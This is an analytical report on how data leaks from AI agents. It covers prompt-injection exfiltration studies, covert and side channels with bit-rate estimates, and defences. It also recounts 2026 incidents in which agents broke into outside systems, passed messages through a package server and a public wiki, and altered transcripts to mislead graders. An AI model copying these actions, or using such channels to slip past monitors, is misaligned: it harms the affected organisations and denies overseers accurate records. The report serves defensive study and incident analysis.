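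Few published studies measure how many leaks inspection misses. In *Silent Egress*, researchers at eBay had a small open model summarise web pages that contained planted instructions. Over 480 runs, the attack succeeded about 89% of the time, and checks that read only the agent's answer, not its tool calls, missed 95% of the successful leaks.

The conditions favoured the attacker, because the model had only 7 billion parameters and the researchers gave it the sensitive data directly. I wouldn't apply the 89% figure to a current commercial agent. The missed detections seem more likely to carry over, because they came largely from checking the wrong place, which a stronger model doesn't correct.

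Inspecting traffic at the network level helps, but the researchers tested an attack that split the data across several requests. Splitting the data reduced their measure of leakage in a single request by 73% and got past simple data loss prevention. Defences written into the model's instructions gave little protection. Allow-lists of domains and checks on redirects (where one website forwards a visitor to another) were considerably more effective, but the test did not include a shared service like the one EchoLeak exploited.

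Using a second model as a reviewer worked badly in a small test by DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. The group gave two frontier models a US tax rule, a database query and the query's results, and asked whether the query broke the rule. Each setting had ten queries, half of which complied. The models scored no higher than 50% in any setting, which is what guessing would achieve, and GPT 5.5 rejected every query. The test covered only one tax rule and did not test for leaks, and newer models may well do better. But DAPLab also points out that the reviewer had no information about how data had moved through the query, and a more capable reviewer would still lack it.

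The other methods have the same gap. As DAPLab explains, a filter on tool calls generally can't identify which records contributed to a result, and a filter on outputs can't establish whether a summary was derived in a permitted way. To determine either, software has to follow the data itself, for example by labeling it.

Even an excellent detection rate would not show that no other data left. Researchers measure this rate on a sample of attacks they already know about, whereas an attacker can keep trying until something passes. A filter also leaves the agent a choice of messages, and that choice can carry data, as with the payroll agent's hundred replies. Suppose a filter rejected all but one in a million of the emails the agent might write. Since log₂ 1,000,000 is about 20, it would reduce what the choice of email can carry by only about 20 bits. Choosing an email of ordinary length can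 convey far more than that, so an adversarial model would still have plenty of room to hide a message in ordinary text.

### Reducing the sender's choices

Operators can get further by limiting what the model can choose. For rendered content, the bluntest measure is to show replies as plain text and fetch nothing automatically. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, ranks text-only interfaces as the safest, followed by image previews and then interactive web pages. Microsoft took roughly the plain-text approach with its Bing chatbot in May 2023, when it used a content security policy to stop images from loading in general, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

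Limiting outbound requests works only if the limits cover every feature that can fetch something. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests to reduce leaks caused by prompt injection. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point bypassed it. ChatGPT could preview web pages inside a conversation, and a previewed page could open a new window that the restrictions did not cover. In the desktop app, data could leak without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

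An operator can use fixed templates for tool arguments. At the payroll company, ordinary code could take the firm's registration number from the landlord's letter and insert it into a standard register query, so the model would choose neither the address nor the wording. If the code also ran this query for every application, before the agent read any salary, the lookup could not depend on the salary. This is a small instance of Lampson's masking, and it gives up flexibility in the same way.

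Templates don't work for an agent that has to browse the web. OpenAI considered an allow-list of reputable sites but found that many of them redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. It also found that a strict list produces frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

In January 2026 OpenAI therefore described a check on the exact address. The company runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, ChatGPT looks for that address in the crawler's index. The agent may open the address if it is listed. Otherwise, ChatGPT tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

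This test is clever because it checks whether the crawler has already recorded an address instead of judging what the address contains. If the crawler recorded the address without access to any conversation, the address is very unlikely to contain something the agent has just read in one. Encoding a salary in an address doesn't help it pass, because the check doesn't depend on recognising the salary. OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address itself.

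Incomplete coverage is again a practical weakness. Embrace The Red notes that an earlier version of OpenAI's link check, introduced in December 2023, was missing from the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone, and warns that developers of new features may not know they need to use the current one.

A more basic limit is that the agent still chooses which permitted address to open, and that choice can depend on a secret. By the count already used for replies and emails, a visit to one of N permitted addresses carries at most

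log₂ N bits.

Only addresses whose visits the attacker can observe count towards N. That excludes most pages in an index of billions, because their owners have nothing to do with the attacker. But an attacker who runs a website can read its log, and even a small site may have many pages in the index. Embrace The Red uses 36 pages as an example, and says that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the problem. With N = 36, each visit carries up to about 5.2 bits. Identifying one of the payroll company's thousand possible salaries takes about 10 bits, so two visits could be enough, since they allow 36 × 36 = 1,296 combinations. With 1,024 pages, one visit would be enough. The full salary table of 50,000 bits would need about 5,000 visits to such a site, and an operator would have a good chance of noticing those in a log.

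Embrace The Red suggests that the agent should never open the same address twice in a session, or that ChatGPT should keep a stored copy and reuse it. Either measure limits the total leak, which could otherwise grow by up to 5.2 bits with every further visit to one of the 36 pages. If the agent can fetch each page only once, the sequence of visits can carry at most about 140 bits. If requests also arrive out of order, so that the attacker learns only which pages the agent opened, the maximum falls to 36 bits. These figures exclude anything the attacker learns from the timing of the visits.

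Reducing N to 1 doesn't reduce the total to zero. An agent with a single permitted address can still choose whether to open it, and an outsider who watches for the visit learns up to one bit. The register lookup in the opening example revealed the tenant's salary this way, and one bit would be enough to reveal whether the director earns more than a rival's offer.

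## Timing, message size and shared resources

The payroll agent's two permitted replies, "approved" and "refused", differ in length by one letter. If the gateway encrypts the replies, an eavesdropper on the landlord's Wi-Fi can't read them, but the encrypted "approved" is still one byte longer. Anyone who measures the message learns whether the tenant earns enough. The gateway's log contains only a permitted reply to the right landlord.

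TLS encryption generally adds a fixed amount to a message's length, so an outsider watching the traffic can still work out the original size, as well as see when the message was sent. The outsider may be able to infer something about the contents from size and timing, even if the agent, the gateway and the hosting provider do nothing wrong.

### What encrypted replies reveal

Language model services are especially exposed because they usually stream a reply to the user as the model produces it, one token at a time. Each small piece travels in its own encrypted message, so an observer sees a long series of message sizes and time gaps that depends on the words.

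*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works out token lengths from message sizes and uses a language model to guess the sentences. The attack reconstructed 29% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 55%. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) instead uses the pace of a reply, which depends on its content because many services speed up generation with shortcuts that save more time on some text than on other text. On open-source systems, the pace revealed the topic of a conversation with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, it was enough to tell specific messages apart or identify the user's language.

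In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how widespread the problem was. They assumed an observer, such as an internet provider or a government, who records encrypted traffic and wants to find everyone asking about one subject, in this case whether money laundering is legal. They sent 28 models 100 versions of that question, 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the replies and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

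The researchers used a score that rewards finding the target conversations and avoiding false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%, and the lowest result was 71%. Message sizes alone were enough to identify the target conversations in most cases.

In real traffic the subject would be much rarer, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation in 10,000. For the same number of models, an observer who accepted finding only a fifth of the target conversations would raise no false alarms. This projection extrapolates far beyond the data. A single false alarm among the 11,716 unrelated questions would have cut the projected share of alarms that were correct from 100% to about 19%.

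The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and some never replied. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral now add text of random length to each piece of a reply. On one model that Microsoft hosts, this reduced the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but Microsoft (2025) no longer considers the attack a practical risk.

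That judgement is reasonable for mass surveillance. In the projection, even for undefended models with scores between 89% and 94%, an observer who wanted to find a tenth of the target conversations would have to accept that at least 97% of the alarms were false. The judgement is less reassuring when the observer has only a few possibilities to choose between. Someone watching the payroll agent already knows that every conversation is about a salary and only has to tell approvals from refusals.

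Many applications also lack the newer defences. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full defences in only one. In medical and legal applications, its attack recovered on average about 70% of the information in a conversation. The attacker first used the same application to collect sample conversations and their traffic, which is easy with a public service but harder with a company's internal agent.

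### What an agent's traffic adds

An observer can learn more from an agent's traffic than from a chatbot's, because the agent's tool calls add pauses and bursts of data. For *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues recorded encrypted traffic between users and agents. Their classifier was right 94.1% of the time about which of five kinds of work an agent was doing, and 86.7% of the time about which of 50 agents it was.

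Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, studied teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, such as coding, bargaining and contract analysis. They identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy from the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model, compared with 10% for guessing. When they used only one agent's traffic, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team was organised.

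These conditions made the observer's task easier. The researchers captured the traffic before it crossed a real network, all the agents ran the same small model, and the classifier was tested on the same ten kinds of task it had been trained on. Accuracy fell to 52% when the agents were organised differently than in training. The results show that the leak exists, but an observer of a busy company network would probably do worse.

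Running the model in-house removes the traffic to a provider, but any web requests remain. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) found in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* that a research agent visits 70 to 140 sites for each question. They recovered over 73% of the content of users' prompts from which sites the agent visited and when, according to a similarity measure they designed.

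A detailed gateway log contains much of what such an observer sees, so an operator could train a similar classifier on it to estimate the leak. However, *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that traffic analysis needs a trained model for each agent and provider, and gives only probable answers. Most logs also record only the total data in a connection, not the size and time of each message.

### Programs that share a machine

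An agent can leak data without sending a network message. Programs on one computer share its processor, disk and caches (small, fast memories for recently used data). When one program uses a cache heavily, it pushes out another program's data, which slows the other program slightly. Heavy use of the disk or processor has a similar effect. The slowed program can measure its own speed to pick up either a deliberate signal from the other program (a covert channel) or traces of that program's ordinary work (a side channel).

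A network log misses this because neither program sends the other anything. To the operating system, the two programs appear to be doing ordinary computation. If the receiving program has its own internet connection, it can pass the data on, and that transfer will appear only in the receiver's log, if it is logged at all. OpenAI's agents showed in the October 2026 exercise that current models can communicate between virtual machines this way.

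The operating systems paper *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) measured the speed of such a channel between two programs on one processor. Each program had its own part of the cache, so neither could push out the other's data, but they still shared the kernel. One program changed how the kernel used the cache by choosing which services to request, and the other could detect the difference. The channel carried 395 bits per second, and the researchers had not tried to make it fast.

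Cloud hosting multiplies these channels because a provider earns more by putting many customers on the same hardware. Cloudflare Workers, which runs customers' code close to their users, goes further than most. Tens of thousands of its customers can share a single operating system process, according to Schwarzl and Pedersen's *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*. The two Cloudflare engineers worked with university researchers to test whether one customer's program could use Spectre to read another's data. Spectre is a class of attack on processors that work ahead by guessing what a program will do next. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work, but traces remain in the cache.

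*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leaked a login token from a test program at up to 12 bits per second, with 99% accuracy. Cloudflare had fixed the weakness before publication and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Virtual machines separate customers more strongly, but VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam, has also leaked data from public clouds, including a web server's cryptographic key.

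Model providers often keep another kind of shared cache, which stores the work a model has done on recent prompts so that a new prompt with the same beginning gets a faster answer. A customer who gets an unusually quick answer may learn that somebody else recently sent the same text. This leak happens on the provider's machines, and the company that owns the text has no log of it.

### Padding, batching and fixed schedules

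The payroll company can fix the problem described at the start by padding "refused" to eight bytes, which adds only one byte. Free text is harder to protect, because hiding its length completely means padding every message to the longest one allowed. Random padding adds less data but leaves the partial leak that Microsoft measured.

A service can also batch several tokens into each message. In McDonald and Bar Or's simulations, batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, but for one OpenAI model the classifier's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Larger batches hide more but make the text arrive in bursts. Injecting dummy messages instead keeps the text flowing. This reduced the score for the same OpenAI model from 98.1% to 93.3%, and it typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

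The strongest option is to send messages of equal size at fixed times, with dummy messages when there is no real data to send. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) reports that one such design, BuFLO, can in theory remove the differences between traffic patterns, but more than doubles the bandwidth. NetShaper, a newer system, lets an operator accept some leakage in return for lower overhead, with a mathematically guaranteed limit on the leak.

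Delays must be designed as carefully as message sizes. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence for model providers' caches that delays quick answers so that they look like slow ones. If the service holds back only the first piece of a reply, the following pieces pile up and arrive in a burst, which reveals the delay. Delaying replies to match the average slow answer also fails, because the slowest answers still stand out. *Mirage* therefore delays replies to nearly the longest normal wait, but only for requests that look like an attack, so ordinary users still get quick answers.

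Agents are in one respect easier to protect than chatbots, because often nobody is watching the text appear. The payroll gateway could hold all replies until five o'clock, make them the same length and send them together. Landlords would wait up to a day, and the company would need almost no extra bandwidth. If the agent missed the deadline for one request, an observer could still learn something from the missing reply. Predictive mitigation schemes limit how much can be learned this way.

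This schedule wouldn't cover the agent's calls to an outside model, which have to follow one another quickly. Pouryousef and colleagues removed all size information from their data and still identified the task 54% to 59% of the time. To hide the pattern completely, an operator would have to fix the number and timing of the calls too, and pay for dummy calls to the model. For research agents, Jeong and colleagues tried decoy questions and a narrower choice of sites, which reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average.

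### Clocks, separate hardware and time protection

A receiver needs some way to measure time, so an operator might try to take away its clock. Cloudflare Workers freezes the clock while a program computes, but an attack still succeeded because a program can get the time from an outside server. Cloudflare can't block that communication, since it is largely what its customers' programs are for. An agent that browses the web can get the time the same way. Making the clocks less precise, an older technique called fuzzy time, only slows the receiver down.

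Separate hardware is a more dependable defence. If the payroll agent has a machine to itself, no other program can detect its use of the processor or cache. But the operator pays for capacity that sits idle between requests, and still has to consider any storage or network equipment the machine shares with others. In September 2025, Cloudflare chose a cheaper measure, a processor feature that blocks one customer's code from reading another's memory. Schwarzl and Pedersen say this reduces the leak but does not fully protect against Spectre.

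Time protection aims to prevent timing channels between programs that share a processor. Ge and colleagues built it into an experimental version of seL4, a small operating system kernel designed for security. Their kernel divides the larger caches between programs and gives each program its own copy of the kernel. Whenever the processor switches programs, the kernel clears the smaller caches and waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the time taken doesn't reveal how much there was to clear.

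On an Intel processor, clearing the smallest caches took at most about 27 microseconds per switch. Switches typically come 10 to 100 milliseconds apart, so the overhead is well below 1%. The 395-bit channel nearly disappeared, but another channel, through a mid-sized cache, still carried about 0.05 bits per use, down from 2.7, because there was no way to clear everything on that processor.

Later work added the missing hardware. In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) designed an instruction that clears all such traces from a simple processor. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) extended the idea to a faster and more complex processor, reducing performance by 1.0%. Both processors are open-source designs, but most clouds run on Intel, AMD or Arm chips.

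A proof would be better than measurements, because measurements can't rule out a leak. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the existing proof that seL4 keeps information separate doesn't model time. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, developed a formal model that could add time, but had not yet integrated it with the full seL4 proof. Their model assumes a single processor core, though hardly any server has only one, and programs that never communicate, which excludes an agent that answers requests.

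### Whether these channels are too slow to matter

The risk from a timing channel depends on the size of the secret and the time available, although people often dismiss these channels as too slow or noisy to worry about. The table below applies three measured rates to the secrets from the payroll example, a cryptographic key and a long report.

| Secret | 120 bits per hour (Cloudflare, earlier test) | 12 bits per second (Cloudflare, later test) | 395 bits per second (seL4, unprotected) |
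|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the director earns more than a rival's offer (1 bit) | 30 seconds | under a second | under a second |
| A cryptographic key (256 bits) | about 2 hours | 21 seconds | under a second |
| The salary table (50,000 bits) | 17 days | 69 minutes | 2 minutes |
| A one-megabyte report (8 million bits) | 7.6 years | 8 days | 6 hours |

So the objection holds for bulk data on a slow channel, but not for keys, passwords or single facts. Cloudflare called 120 bits per hour "obviously still fast enough to be a problem", though it measured that rate under ideal conditions.

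Noise slows a channel because the sender has to repeat data, but it rarely makes the channel useless. The Cloudflare attack worked on busy production machines, and it only needed more measurements when load was heavy.

The best attack known so far is also a poor guide to the maximum rate. The later Cloudflare test was 360 times as fast as the earlier one, mainly because the researchers had found better techniques. Cloudflare had assumed that an attack would be too slow to leak anything useful within a 30-second limit on computing time, but the researchers kept a single run going for more than 20 hours.

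Operators still have good reasons to deal with simpler leaks first. A covert channel through shared hardware needs a cooperating sender and a receiving program on the same machine. A careless agent has no reason to use one, and an attacker using prompt injection will usually find an open link or tool easier. Covert channels matter most to an operator who claims that the log records all outbound data, or who has to assume that the model is adversarial.

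For such an operator, even a very small leak can add up. Ge and colleagues describe their protected kernel channel, which they estimate carries 0.0006 bits per use, as "closed or negligible". The programs could use it 500 times a second, so if that estimate is accurate, it carries about 0.3 bits per second, or 26,000 bits a day. At that rate, leaking the whole salary table would take just under two days. Shutting the agent down after ten minutes would limit the leak to about 180 bits.

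## What investigators could reconstruct from the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own logs and found that Claude models had broken into real systems too. Reports about Google's Gemini and other OpenAI agents followed. Each time, investigators had to work out afterwards what the agents had done and what data had moved, so the incidents are a practical test of the operators' logs.

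| Incident | When it happened | When the operator found or acknowledged it | What led to that |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | A security alert, then a comparison of records with Hugging Face |
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | Anthropic's search after OpenAI's announcement |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | Anthropic gathering transcripts for outside investigators |
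| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with messages | 24 May–2 July | Early September | Outside researchers and journalists |

### OpenAI's warnings before the break-in

The agents in the Hugging Face case were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without internet access and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared a package server, Artifactory.

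OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board, or what security researchers would call a storage channel. A table at the end of the report lists an earlier file, which an agent wrote on 20 April, 18 days before the report's narrative begins. OpenAI calls this only the earliest "confirmed" write of the year.

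Agents left notes on this first board using a shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so they did not need to defeat any access check. A shared login also leaves weak evidence, because a login record doesn't show which agent logged in.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before, and they kept using it until their traffic made the server fail on 4 July.

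The next day, responders found signs of the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and preserved its storage. They restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again. OpenAI says the message board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders of the July response, although responders had linked the June alert to the board eight days earlier. So the records were good enough to reveal the problem, but the company failed to get that finding to the people deciding whether to continue.

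Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity around the package server, and responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's server.

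Investigators needed both companies' records to identify the attacker, because Hugging Face did not know who was attacking it and OpenAI, though aware that its agents were misbehaving, did not know which systems they had reached. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, and that it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

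More affected parties turned up during the investigation. The agents had stored data in a user's account at a company OpenAI does not name, and had relayed requests through a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider. According to The Decoder, a later OpenAI update put the number of other platforms with compromised credentials at four. OpenAI's inventory of models was also incomplete. It reported by 23 July that it had shut down every workload using the family of research models behind most of the attack, but then found another version to shut down on 29 July.

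OpenAI's report gives sizes for some of what the agents took from Hugging Face, including four private code repositories and a private file of 731 megabytes. These figures set a minimum on how much data left, but the report gives no maximum. An operator would need a maximum to claim that at most b bits left by routes outside the log.

OpenAI reacted more strongly to the name-lookup incident, in which an agent in training consulted an outside chatbot before the company's October redesign. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), which treats the case as evidence that such leaks need no attacker, OpenAI then paused tool-use training, evaluation and inference for its most capable models. The company's new rules also changed the default that applied in June. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and responders to a serious alert are expected to pause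 the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What independent investigators could check

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the Hugging Face incident on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. These records show that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

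To estimate how much they were missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the messages. Many transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' machines had been resetting, so the researchers put their coverage of activity on the board at a bit over 90%. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through the package server, but agents had also exchanged some files through outside services.

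A sample of 100 can support only a modest claim about completeness. If a share m of the messages has no matching action in the transcripts, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes none of them is

(1 − m)¹⁰⁰.

If 3% of the 70,000 messages had no match, a random sample of 100 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. So even if the researchers had traced all 100 messages, they could not have ruled out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that about 2,000 of the 70,000 had no match. That hardly matters for understanding how the attack developed, but it matters a good deal for the claim that no other data left, because one message can carry a password.

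The researchers also had reason to doubt some of the entries they had. Many agents believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts, and tried to find ways to make the transcripts look better. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, METR found that an agent had made the record of an action differ from what had happened. All of these were small, obvious experiments. The researchers looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out.

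OpenAI's own report seems to conflict with METR's finding of altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. In the report, OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their records, but denies that any attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". OpenAI's monitors may have read a different copy, or the company may not have counted small experiments. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing and did not check its claims. Until somebody explains the difference, it seems safer to assume that an agent may be able to alter a transcript, and to keep a second record that the agent's machine cannot reach.

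The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the machines running the server. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have changed old messages, because they had little reason to, but again could not rule it out. OpenAI lists credentials for its security monitoring sensors among the 956 stored secrets that agents read on 19 July. The report doesn't describe agents using them against the monitoring tool, but an investigator would want to check that tool's records from that day against another source.

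METR's investigation had limits that more complete logs would not have removed. OpenAI restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the first messages in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to analyse them. The model made mistakes that the researchers were slow to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

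The records showed what the agents did more clearly than why they did it. The Decoder describes the goal as stealing test solutions, but METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. METR also does not know why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

### Searches of old logs at Anthropic and Google

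Anthropic started looking through its old cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which had found three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other and left the connection open.

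In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before its announcement, and neither had noticed anything. Without the transcripts, it's quite possible that nobody would have discovered the incidents.

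In September, Anthropic explained that the review's automated search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident that had happened about seven months earlier, in January. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, draws the lesson that "an audit is only as credible as its coverage". Readers could not tell whether the original figure of 141,006 runs was complete, because they had no way of knowing how many runs should have been included.

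Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the first review because the search was larger and Anthropic could see that it caught known cases. But four cases are a small test, and the first scan could have missed leaks that put no address in the transcript, such as a signal in the timing of an agent's actions.

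Using a model as the reviewer adds another risk, because it may believe what the agent wrote. Anthropic tested new monitors, separate from this search, on the old incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving the malicious package. Claude had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, so the monitors concluded that no real harm was occurring. The company had made a similar mistake. In July it attributed the attacks to Claude's belief that the targets were part of the exercise. In September, describing the same logged actions, it admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

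In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases. These included Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency but withheld the names of the organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a fair reason, but without the names, outsiders can't compare Anthropic's account with the sites' logs.

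A log can also fail without any agent interfering. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant for internal use, that was active from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rated Anthropic's models. It stopped the company's filters from blocking dangerous requests and turned off the logging of flagged messages. The raw conversations still existed and could be searched later. But anyone who had checked only the log of flagged messages would have found it empty and might have been reassured.

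Google has published much less about its own case. In May 2026, during tests that Irregular also ran, Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations. Reuters and The Guardian made this public in September. According to Raftari, Google had not announced the incidents because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. Google said that Gemini had stopped in all three cases, but by then it had already gained access. Without a technical report, Raftari could not establish which version of the model was involved, how long it had access or what data it saw.

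### Evidence from outside the laboratories

Outsiders reconstructed the wiki incident almost entirely without OpenAI's logs. For nearly six weeks, agents from one of the company's evaluations added thousands of pages to a public wiki that German-speaking software developers had maintained for about 25 years. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that the site's administrator was deleting pages by 19 June. Researchers later connected the activity to OpenAI, partly through visits from internet addresses associated with the company.

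OpenAI's August report on Hugging Face covers the same months but doesn't mention the wiki. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident in early September, and TechRadar accused it of keeping quiet for weeks. The company replied that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour. An operator's published account may therefore be accurate about one incident but omit another.

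The wiki also shows how much a count depends on which log investigators have. Four researchers first published the site's revision history, which contains 14,591 saved changes under 3,103 user names. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, added the site's request log, which also records page views and searches. That log has about 5.2 million entries and 7,254 names, and 2,578 of those names do not appear in the revision history because they never saved a page or opened one for editing.

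One agent could use several names, so counting names does not give the number of agents. Lütje estimates that the activity came from about 876 separate runs, but other ways of reconstructing them give anything from 800 to 1,400. A request for a page proves only that somebody asked for it, not that the page arrived or that the agent used it. Lütje first concluded from the request log that agents were picking up habits from pages they had read, but withdrew this because other explanations fitted equally well. Settling the question would take the agents' transcripts, which OpenAI has not released. Because those transcripts are unavailable, *LLM WikiLeaks* (2026), another outside analysis of the posts, calls its findings a lower bound on what agents can do.

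A site's log is hard for the agents' operator to dispute, but it covers only that site. If the agents also used another wiki whose administrator kept no logs, or never looked at them, outside researchers would find nothing there.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. According to OpenAI, the institute also discovered two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of them, the model used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. Neither laboratory's log alone would have shown the token's whole path.

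### "No evidence" and "none"

After an incident, a company's investigators can normally say only that they looked and found nothing else. The company usually wants to say that nothing else happened, and how well the search supports that claim depends on how likely it was to find something if it was there.

Suppose the payroll company has had one leak, and its investigators think there is a 20% chance that salary data also went somewhere else. Write p for that chance and d for the probability that their search would detect such a leak. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance of a leak is

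p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If a search that catches 95% of leaks finds nothing, the chance that a leak occurred falls from 20% to about 1%. If the search catches only half of leaks, the chance falls to 11%. If a leak would have used a route that no log covers, the search can't detect it, and the chance stays at 20% however many transcripts the investigators read.

A search finds a leak only if the logs recorded it, the investigators included those logs, and the search method can identify the leak in them. If the chances of these are 95%, 90% and 90%, the chance of finding a leak that happened, d, is their product, about 77%. A search that finds nothing then lowers a 20% suspicion to roughly 5%. Anthropic's July review could not have found the January incident because it did not include the relevant logs.

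OpenAI mostly words its negative findings as statements about what it looked for and didn't find. Agents had replaced a trusted piece of software on the package server with their own version, and OpenAI "found no evidence" that any other workload had fetched or run it. A server's download records can often answer that narrow question, but agents had administrator access to this server for part of the time. OpenAI's investigation also "has not identified evidence" of any wider effect on the company whose user account the agents had used for storage.

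Elsewhere the same report states categorically that the incident had "no impact on OpenAI's customer data, product functionality, or availability". This may well be true, but the report doesn't explain how OpenAI checked, and by 19 July the agents had administrator access to a research cluster and had read hundreds of stored secrets. Modal was just as firm that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", but that denial covers only the platform, and the agents had taken over a customer's application running on it.

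Anthropic's September statement that it "found no other cases of similar or worse severity" left room for milder cases, and a month later the company published some. The October report is similarly qualified, judging the harm to be minimal in the "cases we've identified to date". But in a single post, Anthropic made nearly the same point both with and without such a qualification. The post first says that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions", and later that the company found "no evidence" of attempts to evade oversight. A review of transcripts can support the later claim, but the first would also require that no attempt had escaped the review.

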